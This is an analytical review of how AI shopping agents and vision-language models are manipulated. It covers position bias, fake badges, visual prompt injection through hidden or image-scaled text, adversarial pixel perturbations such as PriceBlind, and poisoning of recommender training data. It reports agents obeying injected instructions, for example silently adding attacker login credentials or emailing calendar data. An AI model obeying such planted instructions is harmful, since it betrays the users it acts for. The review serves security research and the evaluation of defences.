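The first item on a page often has the first label. If an agent chooses from a numbered list and answers "1", it may favour the product, its position or the number. *Seeing Like a Shopper* describes an experiment that separates the three, using images of a shelf unit with 12 products on four shelves. Over a series of images, each product appeared once in every position, while the labels A to L ran in reading order, in reverse or at random. The researchers then split each option's utility into parts for the product, its position and its letter.

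The tests covered three current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Labelling a product A multiplied its odds of being chosen by 2.3 to 8.8, compared with an average letter in the same position. When the labels ran from M to X, M had a much smaller advantage, so A's advantage came more from the letter itself than from being the first label. Moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top roughly doubled or tripled its odds.

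The models read labels on the bottom shelf about as accurately as those on the top one, so poor legibility does not explain their preference for the top shelf. When the researchers turned the image upside down but kept the labels upright, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash favoured the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. GPT-6 Luna's preference was partly for the top of the image and partly for the top shelf itself. When the researchers sent each shelf as a separate image, in random order, Claude Haiku 5.5 strongly favoured whichever shelf came first, and Qwen3.8-Flash did so more weakly. These two models therefore seem to favour the top shelf mostly because it comes early in the input.

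The label and position biases were similar across product categories, so the researchers could estimate them once and subtract them. On photos of real shelves, this cut how often Qwen3.8-Flash chose the first letter from 37.3% to 10.0%, close to the 9.0% expected from an even choice. A specific request also outweighed both biases, so label and position matter most when several products fit the request.

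Agents that return screen coordinates have no label to favour, but they could still favour a position. The experiment used letters as labels, so it does not show whether agents would favour the number 1 as much as the letter A.

### More reasoning helps, up to a point

Some newer evidence suggests that position affects agents' choices less when they reason for longer. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models. The agents were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, and least likely to inspect those in the middle, though rank affected them less than it affects people. When the agents chose a listing, position mattered mainly at low reasoning effort.

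In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from reasoning in simulated marketplaces where one product was objectively best for the user. With neutral presentation, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort bought that product every time. Giving other products sponsored placement cut the rate to 63.3%, and ranking them higher in the search results cut it to 75%. When the site used these and six other sales tactics together, the model bought the best product 51.7% of the time at low effort and 90% at high effort.

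High effort did not help in a catalogue of more than 2,000 products spread over 88 pages of results. With all eight tactics in use, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first page in all 50 attempts and never bought the best product. With neutral presentation, it succeeded in 90% of attempts.

Li and colleagues also moved one inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top, changing nothing else. The agent opened the product's page in 45 of 60 trials when it was in its normal place and in all 60 when it was in the sponsored slot, while purchases rose from 0 to 48. The agent had usually opened the page even when the product was lower down, so most of the increase in purchases can't come from the agent discovering the product.

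### Blurring the photo and blurring the card

Yu and colleagues found that blurring only the target's photo, at any of four strengths, made no significant difference to the click rate. Blurring the whole card, including its text, reduced the click rate of OpenAI's agent from 36.4% to between 2% and 6%. At the strongest blur, the agent mentioned the item in only 6.4% of trials, so it apparently could no longer tell what the item was.

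Qwen3-VL was an exception. Its click rate fell from 32% to between 6% and 10% with the three weaker photo blurs, although it mentioned the item about as often as before. But the strongest blur had a smaller effect, and changing the font to Arial also cut the rate to 10%, so it is hard to attribute the drops to blurring.

Yu and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that agents rely heavily on text to understand and choose items. The results fit that explanation, but they don't show that photos are irrelevant. A blurred photo of a laptop still shows its shape and colour, which may be all the agent needs. Blurring a photo is also a poor test of what a better one would add, since an agent could ignore sharpness and still respond to warm light or a furnished room. And a blurred card hides the price and rating, which gives the agent a good reason to choose something else.

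*Visual Persuasion* left out this text, so the models had to choose by the photo. *Seeing Like a Shopper* provides further evidence that models use pictures when they have little else. It compared three models' preferences when they saw product photos with their preferences when they read a list of product names. After correction for measurement noise, the correlation was only 0.56 to 0.60, compared with above 0.9 for most changes of camera angle, lettering or wording. The models evidently got information from the photos that they didn't get from the names.

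None of these experiments replaced an ordinary photo with a more attractive one while keeping the card's text visible, so it is unknown how much less an edited photo would gain on a full results page.

### Which of these can a seller use?

The site owner can make every change that Yu and colleagues tested, but a seller may have to buy a sponsored slot to move up the page. If the agent's software numbers items in page order, the site's ranking also determines which item is number 1.

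Sellers may be able to get some of the effect of a coloured card by adding a frame to the product photo or cropping it more tightly, where the marketplace's rules allow it. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, a yellow frame around one product multiplied its share of choices by 4.4 to 5.8, which would raise an even share of about 8% to between 37% and 48%. Showing the pack about 30% larger multiplied its share by about 1.4 with Qwen3.8-Flash. The shelves in that test showed no prices or reviews, though, so the agents had less other information to base their choices on than they would on a real results page.

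## What happens when words or badges are put into the picture?

A coloured frame can draw a model towards a product without giving it any information. Words in a photo can do more because a VLM reads them. An agent may believe a "best seller" badge even if it is false, and it may obey an order written in the image, which is called a visual prompt injection. An agent can learn to ignore orders from web pages, but it still has to accept facts from them, such as the price. A filter that looks for injected orders will miss a false badge because the badge contains no order.

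### An invented badge

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested the effect of false claims in a product photo. Their simulated shop sold Diet Pepsi in packs of 8, 12 and 15, and they asked an agent, the Browser Use software running GPT-5, to select the best option. With the original photos, it chose the 15-pack in only 3 of 30 runs. For another 30 runs, they added fabricated bestseller badges and other misleading signs of popularity and quality to the 15-pack's photo, but left the page's text and layout unchanged. In a third set of 30 runs, the 15-pack had both the badges and a low customer rating.

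| Pack | Original photos | Badges on the 15-pack | Badges and a low rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cans | 70.0% | 20.0% | 63.3% |
| 8 cans | 20.0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 15 cans | 10.0% | 76.7% | 23.3% |

The badges raised the 15-pack's selection rate from 10% to 76.7% (23 of 30 runs). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%, but even 59% is far above the 10% baseline.

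A user who asks for the "best" option may well want the one that most people buy, so the agent's choice would have been reasonable if the badge had been true. But the platform, not the seller, knows which pack sells best. The agent's mistake was to trust a picture that the seller controls, as with the invented swimming pools in *Visual Persuasion*.

The low rating undid most of the effect. Wang and colleagues stress that the 15-pack still did better than its original 10%, and conclude that ratings alone do not neutralise the badges. That comparison is weak because the difference between 3 runs and 7 could easily be chance, and the researchers did not test the low rating without the badges. If the rating alone would have cut the 15-pack's selection rate to zero, the badges still had a considerable effect.

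Other models might give less weight to the rating. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues planted a malicious text review that tried to make the agent cancel an order. When the star rating beside the review contradicted it, the attack's success rate fell from 55.6% to 19.4% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The badge experiment used only GPT-5, one brand and one style of badge. Wang and colleagues present it as proof that such an attack is possible and leave systematic measurement to future work.

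### A "best deal" that costs more

The Diet Pepsi agent had no firm condition to break. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, gave agents one, such as buying the cheapest item. Each of their 200 test scenarios, drawn from Amazon, eBay and Taobao, offered one expensive item and one cheap one. The paper is mainly about PriceBlind, an attack that uses invisible pixel changes, but it also tests a visible "Best Deal" label and a pop-up for comparison. These are the shares of scenarios in which the model picked the expensive item:

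| Agent or model | Unaltered | "Best Deal" label | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 4% | 32% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 15% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 13% | 18% |

The label contradicted a price on the same screen, yet it misled the three commercial models in roughly one scenario out of six. It misled Mobile-Agent-v2, a phone agent that ran on an older open model, about twice as often. A false claim can evidently lead an agent to choose an unsuitable product, not just influence its choice between two suitable ones.

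The pop-up is closer to an order than a claim, since it is modelled on an earlier attack that put malicious instructions in pop-ups. Most sellers also can't use it, because they can upload a photo but can't open a window over the marketplace's page.

These figures are dated, because all three commercial models are from 2024. Each of these models also received only one screenshot and had to return one set of coordinates, so it could not open the product page or check the cart, where it might have noticed the price.

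### An order to choose this product

An agent has no reliable way to tell its user's orders from orders it finds on a page. Wang and colleagues explain that both enter the same running record of the task, which the model uses to choose its next action. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, but a sentence in a photo can still influence what the model does.

Seip and Hein tested a very plain version of this attack. In their mock shop with five products, they wrote a short instruction to choose the product across its photo. Over four open models, this raised the average selection rate from 20.7% to 35.5%. The average hides large differences between models, and between prompts that asked the model to reason before acting and prompts that asked only for an action. Averaging Seip and Hein's results within each group of prompts gives these rates:

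| Model | Reasoning, clean | Reasoning, with text | Action only, clean | Action only, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 20.4% | 51.1% | 20.2% | 24.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 22.8% | 42.5% | 23.0% | 39.0% |
| EvoCUA | 21.4% | 37.5% | 19.9% | 38.9% |
| Kimi-VL | 18.3% | 24.3% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

Qwen3-VL chose the labelled product about half the time when it reasoned first, but the text had little effect when it returned only an action. This is probably because of position bias, which its choices on unaltered images had already suggested in that format. Seip and Hein attribute Kimi-VL's results to a bias towards the first position. An agent that always clicks the first item will ignore an instruction in the third photo.

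GLM-4.6V and EvoCUA followed the text under both kinds of prompt. They are reasoning models, so they may work through the options even when prompted only for an action.

The attacker needs no access to the model, and the same text works on some models that other developers adapted from Qwen3-VL. With two of the reasoning prompts, Qwen3-VL chose the labelled product 55% of the time, and two adapted versions chose it 57% and 50% of the time. A third, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, chose it 34% of the time.

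The experiment did not include a photo with neutral words, such as washing instructions, so some of the gain may come from large letters drawing the model's attention, or from the model reading the order as a recommendation. Seip and Hein included the text only as a comparison for PRAC, their attack with near-invisible pixel changes. They do not consider the text practical for a web shop because shoppers would easily spot it.

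### Words that a person does not see

An attacker can get around that objection by hiding the text, for example with faint contrast. People read small print mainly by differences in brightness, so they easily miss pale letters on an equally pale background. A model receives the picture as numbers, so it can still read letters that differ from their background by a small but consistent amount.

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, showed that text hidden in a web page could steer Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions on a page in faint light blue text on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot, Comet passed the hidden words to its model without separating them from the user's question,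 and the model treated the hidden words as commands to use the browser's tools. Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1, 2025, and published it on October 21.

The same post describes a flaw in another AI browser, Fellou, which followed instructions written in plain sight on a page the user had only asked it to open. Hiding the words was not needed to fool the model and would only have kept people from noticing them.

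Attackers can also hide text by exploiting image resizing. If a user uploads a photo 960 pixels square, an AI system's software might shrink it to 240 pixels square before passing it to the model. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who knows which pixels survive can alter only those, about 6% of the total. The altered pixels are scattered specks at full size, but they form letters once the software removes the pixels between them.

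Most software shrinks an image by blending neighbouring pixels instead of discarding some of them. But the common methods give some pixels much more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate the changes in those pixels and calculate what the smaller image will look like.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes successful attacks of this kind on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, an AI service from another company. The researchers hid their text in the dark areas of ordinary-looking pictures. In one demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini's command-line tool, which then emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool was configured to take such actions without the user's confirmation.

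The attacker has to know how each product shrinks images. Trail of Bits worked this out by submitting test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and examining the distortions. The user may have no way to notice. Google's Vertex AI Studio, for example, displayed the full-size picture while the model received the shrunken one.

A product photo would be harder to use this way. The shop may resize it on upload, and the browser shrinks it again to fit the results page. Shoppers would also see any words that appeared at either stage. To reach only the agent, the words would have to appear when the agent's software resizes the whole screenshot, and the seller doesn't control where the photo falls in that screenshot.

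In July, Davison's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reported InkJect, which the security company DeepKeep called a new class of vulnerability. The finding came from DeepKeep itself, and ThreatCluster's *DeepKeep Reveals InkJect* (2026) traces the news to PR Newswire, a press release service, on July 1. DeepKeep hid instructions in images stored in public code repositories, for example as white text on a white background. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use, without mentioning it.

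DeepKeep found GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 susceptible. These models are much newer than those in Qian and Kang's test, so the weakness outlasted the 2024 generation. But Davison says only that success rates varied between models, without giving figures, and DeepKeep has an interest in the result as a security company. Brave had also shown near-invisible text working on Comet nine months earlier. More usefully, DeepKeep found that slanted or distorted text got past scanners that extract words from images, while the models could still read it. A marketplace that scanned product photos for hidden instructions could miss them for the same reason.

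### How often current agents obey

None of these accounts gives a figure for how often the attack works. AI developers publish success rates for prompt injection in general, and some of their tests deliver the attack through the screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, includes a test of browser agents in 110 simulated environments. The malicious instruction appears in either a screenshot or the text of a page, and Anthropic does not report the two separately. Professional testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and each newer model was tested with ten attempts per environment.

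| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Anthropic calls the combined safeguards auto mode. One inspects incoming content for injected instructions, and the other blocks actions that look dangerous. With both on, only one attempt succeeded across all four models.

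When Fable 5.1 was tested without safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came after the system had handed the session to an older Claude model. The system does this when a request triggers one of its filters for dangerous topics, which happened in about 16% of attempts. By these figures, attacks worked roughly 12% of the time after a handover and just under 1% of the time otherwise. A user may therefore get a model that is less resistant to attacks than the one they selected.

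Anthropic tested agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface and so depend heavily on what is on the screen. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 twice in 2,800 attempts (0.07%), with or without the check on incoming content. It succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.18% of attempts when the model reasoned first and in 3.57% when it did not. Qwen3-VL, by contrast, followed the text on the photo more often when it reasoned.

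Attack success rates were much higher at the start of the year. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February tests on graphical interfaces, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the September test, 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 breached only 2 of the 14 scenarios, or 14%. The attackers in the two tests may have differed in strength, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

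Independent testing found broadly similar results. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark built from 1,804 attacks that worked on many models in public competitions. With up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall and 4.1% in graphical interfaces, where most of the successes occurred. The lowest success rate against another developer's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most other models were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models had their general filters on but no protection specific to prompt injection, which the other developers' public services may have had.

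A low score can rise when the attacks change. The Decoder reported a score of 2.0% for Opus 5 on this benchmark after 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September figures, which included newer attacks from Gray Swan, the same model scored 4.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the new model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

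The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark are meant to cause serious harm, such as leaked private data, destroyed files or unintended payments. An order to pick one white lamp over another is much closer to what the user wants, so it may be harder to resist. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting instructions in the text of their simulated shop, using two agents that ran on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the injected order promoted another product in the category the user wanted, it succeeded in 71% of runs with one agent and 79% with the other. The rates were 31% and 28% for a product in a different category, and 6% and 28% for an order to do something other than make a purchase.

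The user's request also affected how often attacks worked. In another test of induced purchases, the attack succeeded in 77.8% of runs when the user had authorised the agent to complete the purchase and said it was urgent. Without the authorisation the rate was 66.0%, and without the urgency it was 61.1%. Agents seem most exposed when they can follow the injected instruction without exceeding what the user has allowed. Anthropic likewise found that the attacks that succeeded in its browser test were all in low-severity scenarios. Its 0% attack success rate with safeguards is therefore only weak evidence about photos designed just to get a click.

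## How can invisible pixel changes alter what a model takes an image to mean?

A perturbation changes the embedding that a model computes from a photo, so the model can describe a picture of an apple as an orange. The perturbation contains no words for the model to read or for a filter to find. In shopping tests, the measured effects range from a few percentage points to a wrong click in about four out of five trials. The largest effects came from attackers who had the model's internals and knew the page layout.

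### The first adversarial examples

Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers, models that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a picture a wrong label of their choosing. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one set, the altered pictures looked the same as the originals, but the classifier AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich. The average change was about 0.65% of the colour scale, less than two steps out of 255.

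Random pixel changes are far less harmful than changes computed to fool a particular classifier. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. The computed changes were roughly a sixteenth as strong, but the classifier they targeted got every image wrong. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size. Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data, so an attacker can hope that an image made to fool one model will fool another.

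### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs only multiplication and addition. A linear model, the simplest kind, multiplies each colour value x by a weight w and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The attacker can change each value by at most ε. If they raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, each by the full ε, every change increases the score. With n values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

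A picture 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, the average weight size is 0.001 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Each change adds about 0.00003 to the score on average, but together they add 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314, or about 4.7.

If the score were the utility gap between two initially equally attractive lamps, a shift of 4.7 would raise one lamp's chance of winning from 50% to about 99%. A gap of only 1.1 was enough for the warmer photo to win 75 of 100 comparisons.

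Random noise with the same budget would barely move the score, because most of the increases and decreases would cancel out. If all the weights were the same size, the typical shift would be about 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller than the largest possible shift. Smaller pictures also limit how far the score can move. With the same weights, a picture 32 pixels square has only 3,072 values to change, so the largest possible shift is about 0.1.

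A neural network is not linear, but an attacker with white-box access can calculate its gradient, which gives the direction and strength of each colour value's effect on the output, and use it in place of a linear model's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε in the direction that helps the attacker. In their best-known demonstration, changing a photo's values by the smallest step an 8-bit image can store changed the label the model gave it. Many later attacks take a series of smaller steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and pull back any value that has changed by more than the allowed amount.

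### Why are networks so vulnerable?

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave too much like the linear model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that idea on networks that are exactly linear within small regions but change their behaviour at the boundaries. If the explanation were right, an adversarial image should stay in the same region as the original. But the path from the original to the adversarial image crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction would. The sum above shows how small effects can accumulate, but it does not fully explain how a deep network behaves.

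A newer possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The network represents each feature, such as "striped" or "ceramic", as a direction in its embeddings. In 512 dimensions, at most 512 directions can all be at right angles, so if the network represents more than 512 features, some of them must overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, a standard classifier that uses 512 numbers to distinguish 1,000 classes.

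An ordinary picture activates few features at once, so the overlaps between features do little harm. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, whose overlaps with a target feature add up to a large false signal for it. The arithmetic is much the same as in the linear case, but applied to features instead of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced it. On a real classifier, the researchers could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that such training makes toy networks discard the features that small changes disrupt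 most easily, which leaves fewer to pack in. Elimadi still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. An attacker can use the gradient to construct the perturbation without knowing the answer.

### Moving a photo towards an idea

A shopping agent has no "best choice" label for an attacker to trigger. But many VLMs process pictures with an encoder trained like CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned pictures. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and further from those of other captions. Pictures and phrases then share a space, where a photo of a lamp should lie close to the words "a ceramic lamp".

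An attacker can therefore choose a phrase, compute its embedding and use the gradient to move a photo towards it. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, used two phrases and tried to increase this quantity:

L = distance from the unwanted phrase − distance from the wanted phrase

Suppose a lamp photo starts at a distance of 1.2 from both "skip this" and "best lamp", so L is zero. A perturbation that moves it to 1.3 from "skip this" and 0.9 from "best lamp" raises L to 0.4. The lamp looks the same to a person because no colour value has changed by more than eight steps, but together these small changes shift the photo's embedding.

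Jiang and colleagues first tested this on objects, where a model's mistakes are easy to identify. They altered photos to make models identify cats as dogs, apples as oranges and so on, then asked four models to describe the results. The attack succeeded in 70.0% of cases with Qwen-2.5VL, 65.8% with GPT-4o, 62.5% with GPT-4.1 and 30.0% with Pixtral Large. These rates slightly overstate how often the new object appeared in the descriptions, because a description that only ruled out the original object also counted as a success. In one case, GPT-4o correctly described the original photo as a partly eaten apple beside a flip phone, but described the altered version as a partly peeled orange.

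Moving a photo's embedding towards that of the phrase "best choice" is less certain to work. A VLM usually passes the image encoder's output to a language model and doesn't have to compare the photo with that phrase. The embedding can move closer to the phrase without the agent choosing the photo more often, so the test has to measure how often the agent chooses it.

### Cross-Modal Preference Steering

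Jiang and colleagues built Cross-Modal Preference Steering, an attack that alters both the image and the text of one listing. GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrites the description and suggests phrases for the image, using the agent's choices as feedback. The attacker needs no access to the agent's internals but must know what users ask for and be able to test drafts on the agent. In a search on an open model, the most effective pair of phrases was "Best" followed by the category as the wanted phrase and "Skip this" as the unwanted one.

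The agents received a general request, such as one for a romantic film or a Bluetooth speaker, and chose from a page of eight films or eight products. Several items fitted each request, so the attack shifted an agent's preference without making it ignore the request. The researchers picked the target item at random and ran 100 rounds for each model and task. An agent choosing at random would select the target 12.5% of the time.

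| Model | Films, text only | Films, text and image | Products, text only | Products, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL 32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

Most of the combined attack's effect came from the text. Adding the image perturbation raised the selection rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points, but made no difference for GPT-4.1 choosing films. Seven of the eight differences favour the combined attack, so the image probably contributes something. But with 100 rounds per figure, even the largest difference, eight points, could be chance. These results are too weak to support the paper's claim that the two channels together are significantly more powerful than either alone.

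A cruder attack that only put superlatives in the product description reached 70% with GPT-4.1, one point below the combined attack. Its wording was far easier to notice, so the combined attack may still be more useful to a seller who wants to avoid detection.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the image alone, which raised the selection rate from 11.8% to 18.8% with GPT-4.1 and from 6.5% to 25.3% with Qwen-2.5-VL. If these rates also come from about 100 rounds each, only the GPT-4.1 rise could be due to chance. The Qwen-2.5-VL rise may be partly due to the researchers having used a Qwen-2.5-VL model to search for effective phrases when preparing the attack.

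In the image-only test, the researchers moved each photo towards a phrase that users often search for, such as "marble table" or "Nike shoes", rather than towards "best". A model could choose such a photo because it seems to match the request more closely. The test therefore doesn't show how much effect an invisible "best choice" signal has without help from the text.

### Buying the expensive item when told to buy the cheapest

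Qian and Kang tested PriceBlind on the same 200 scenarios as the "Best Deal" label. The cheap items cost $10 to $50 and the expensive ones $200 to $2,000. PriceBlind altered only the expensive item's photo, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range, and left the price on the screen.

Without an attack, both phone agents tested clicked the expensive item in 4% of scenarios. With PriceBlind, Mobile-Agent-v2 clicked it in 82% and AppAgent in 79%. Random noise with the same limit on pixel changes led Mobile-Agent-v2 to click it in only 7%. The rate with the visible label was 32%.

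The attack aims to make the model more likely to output the screen coordinates of the expensive item. It also aims to move the photo's embedding towards the average embedding of 500 cheap, plain goods, such as pens, plastic containers and cleaning supplies. The attacker uses pictures of these goods, rather than a phrase, to represent "good value". Qian and Kang claim only that the expensive item's appearance then fits its high price less well, not that the item looks cheap to the model.

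On Mobile-Agent-v2, the agent chose the expensive item 45% of the time with the first aim alone and 39% with the second alone. An agent that could no longer compare prices and clicked at random on one of the two items would choose the expensive one half the time, so confusion alone could explain either result. The full attack's 82% is above that level, which means the perturbation steered the choice.

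The embedding's contribution is less clear. Removing it cut the rate from 82% to 45%. But two older, general-purpose attacks that Qian and Kang ran on the same scenarios reached 65% and 69%, so PriceBlind's advantage over the better one is 13 points.

The attacker also has more information than an ordinary seller. PriceBlind needs the screenshot the agent will see, or a layout stable enough to predict where the item will appear. Qian and Kang acknowledge that this is a stronger assumption than a seller uploading a photo, and they present the experiment as a controlled benchmark. The main figures also depend on white-box access. The attack worked less often on commercial models but still had a substantial effect.

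The user's wording also seems to matter. In a supplementary test, the attack succeeded about 68% of the time when the user set a strict limit of $50 and about 95% when the user asked for "the best deal ASAP". The paper gives no baselines with unaltered images for these requests, and an agent might sometimes judge the expensive item to be the better deal even without the attack.

In another preliminary test, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 52% when the agent received the page's code along with the screenshot, and to 13% when it received only the code. Altered pixels can't influence an agent that never receives them, so the 13% suggests how much results in these smaller tests vary for other reasons.

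### Does attention explain the wrong choice?

Qian and Kang propose that the altered photo draws the model's attention away from the price. They measured how one of the models, Qwen-VL, divided its attention:

| Part of the input | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 32% | 58% |
| Price text | 28% | 11% |
| Everything else | 40% | 31% |

The researchers explain the effect with the formula for attention. A model computes a score for each piece of input and turns the scores into weights with an exponential function, so a modest rise in a score can produce a large rise in weight. If the perturbation adds *a* to the image's score, the image's weight grows by a factor of about e^*a*. When *a* = 0.6, the factor is 1.8, the increase they measured.

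They call this account heuristic, and it has two problems when compared with their own figures. The formula treats the attention on the text as roughly unchanged, but attention weights must add up to 100%. If the image's share rose to 58% and everything else shrank in proportion, the price would have kept about 17%, but it fell to 11%, so the perturbation apparently did more than strengthen the image. However, these figures are averages over many calculations, so they needn't exactly follow a formula for a single layer.

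Under this account, the agent should also start clicking the wrong item once the image outweighs the price text. By these averages, the image already outweighed the price text on clean pages, 32% to 28%, but the agent clicked the wrong item in only 4% of scenarios. Greater weight on the image is evidently not enough to override the price.

Researchers have long disputed whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different patterns of attention could lead to the same prediction in language tasks. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately from the rest of the model, which had learned to work with them. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found that in three families of small vision-language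 models, how sharply a model focused its attention had almost no correlation with whether its answer was correct. But hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention cut accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, so the models did depend on what they attended to.

The best support for the idea comes from PRAC, an attack by Seip and Hein that optimises an image only to attract the model's attention and thereby changes which product the agent selects. This shows that attention can cause a choice, but not that it causes the choice in PriceBlind. PriceBlind optimises the photo directly to produce a particular click, so the change in attention could be a side effect. Researchers could test this by showing the model the altered photo while holding its attention at the values the unaltered photo produces. If the agent went back to the cheap item, the attention explanation would be much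 stronger.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they fail in more than one way. In 45% of the successful attacks that Qian and Kang inspected, the agent acknowledged the high price but called the item good value. In 30%, it ignored the price. In the other 25%, it assigned a neighbouring item's price to the expensive one, which looks more like a misreading of the page than a preference for the photo. The researchers caution that these explanations may be rationalisations.

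### What TRAP counts as success

*TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) reports a 100% success rate on three open models. Unlike the perturbations discussed so far, its method sets no limit on how far a colour value can change. The method moves the photo's embedding towards that of a phrase such as "luxury" or "premium quality", then uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw a new picture from the result. It also penalises visible differences from the original photo and the loss of its distinctive features.

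The 100% figure depends on a lenient definition of success. In each test, the model chose among four pictures, and the attack succeeded if the model chose the target in more than 25 of 100 trials, which is the average for four pictures. A target chosen in 26 trials therefore counts as a success. Kang and colleagues call this a majority threshold, although a majority would be more than 50 trials.

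The search also stops as soon as the selection rate reaches 1/n, or 25% with four pictures. A picture exactly as attractive as its rivals would reach 25% by chance in about half of all 100-trial tests. The search allows up to 20 rounds, so such a picture would almost certainly pass at least one.

TRAP also started from a low point. Kang and colleagues first made a deliberately unattractive version of each of 100 photos and checked that the model chose it less often than the threshold. TRAP then had to bring this version up to an average level. The reported success rate doesn't show that the result was better than the original photo, the comparison that matters to a seller.

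Some of the images probably did better than the minimum, since the researchers report that the success rate stayed high when they raised the threshold. Even so, "100% success" doesn't mean the agent always chose the altered picture. The procedure also uses the rival pictures and repeated answers from the model, which a seller might not have. When Seip and Hein tried TRAP in their mock shop, the agents chose the images it had altered slightly less often than the clean ones.

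### From the live page to the training data

Recommender systems, which rank products or videos for each user, had a similar weakness before shopping agents existed. Some rank items partly by their photos, which sellers often supply. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) described how a seller could move an item up the list by changing its photo in ways people would not notice.

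*VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attacks the data a recommender learns from. The attacker controls a few user accounts and gives them false shopping histories and reviews with subtly altered text and images. The alterations move the target item's representation towards those of popular items in the same category. After training on this material, the recommender promotes the item to other users, even if they never see the altered reviews.

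In the main tests, the attacker controlled 0.1% of users, or about 39 of the 39,387 in a clothing dataset from Amazon. The targets came from the least popular fifth of items, and without an attack they never appeared in ordinary users' top 20 recommendations. After the attack, the target appeared in the top 20 for 71.7% of users in clothing, 58.4% in sports goods and 86.7% in toys. It reached the top five less often, for 11.6% of users in clothing.

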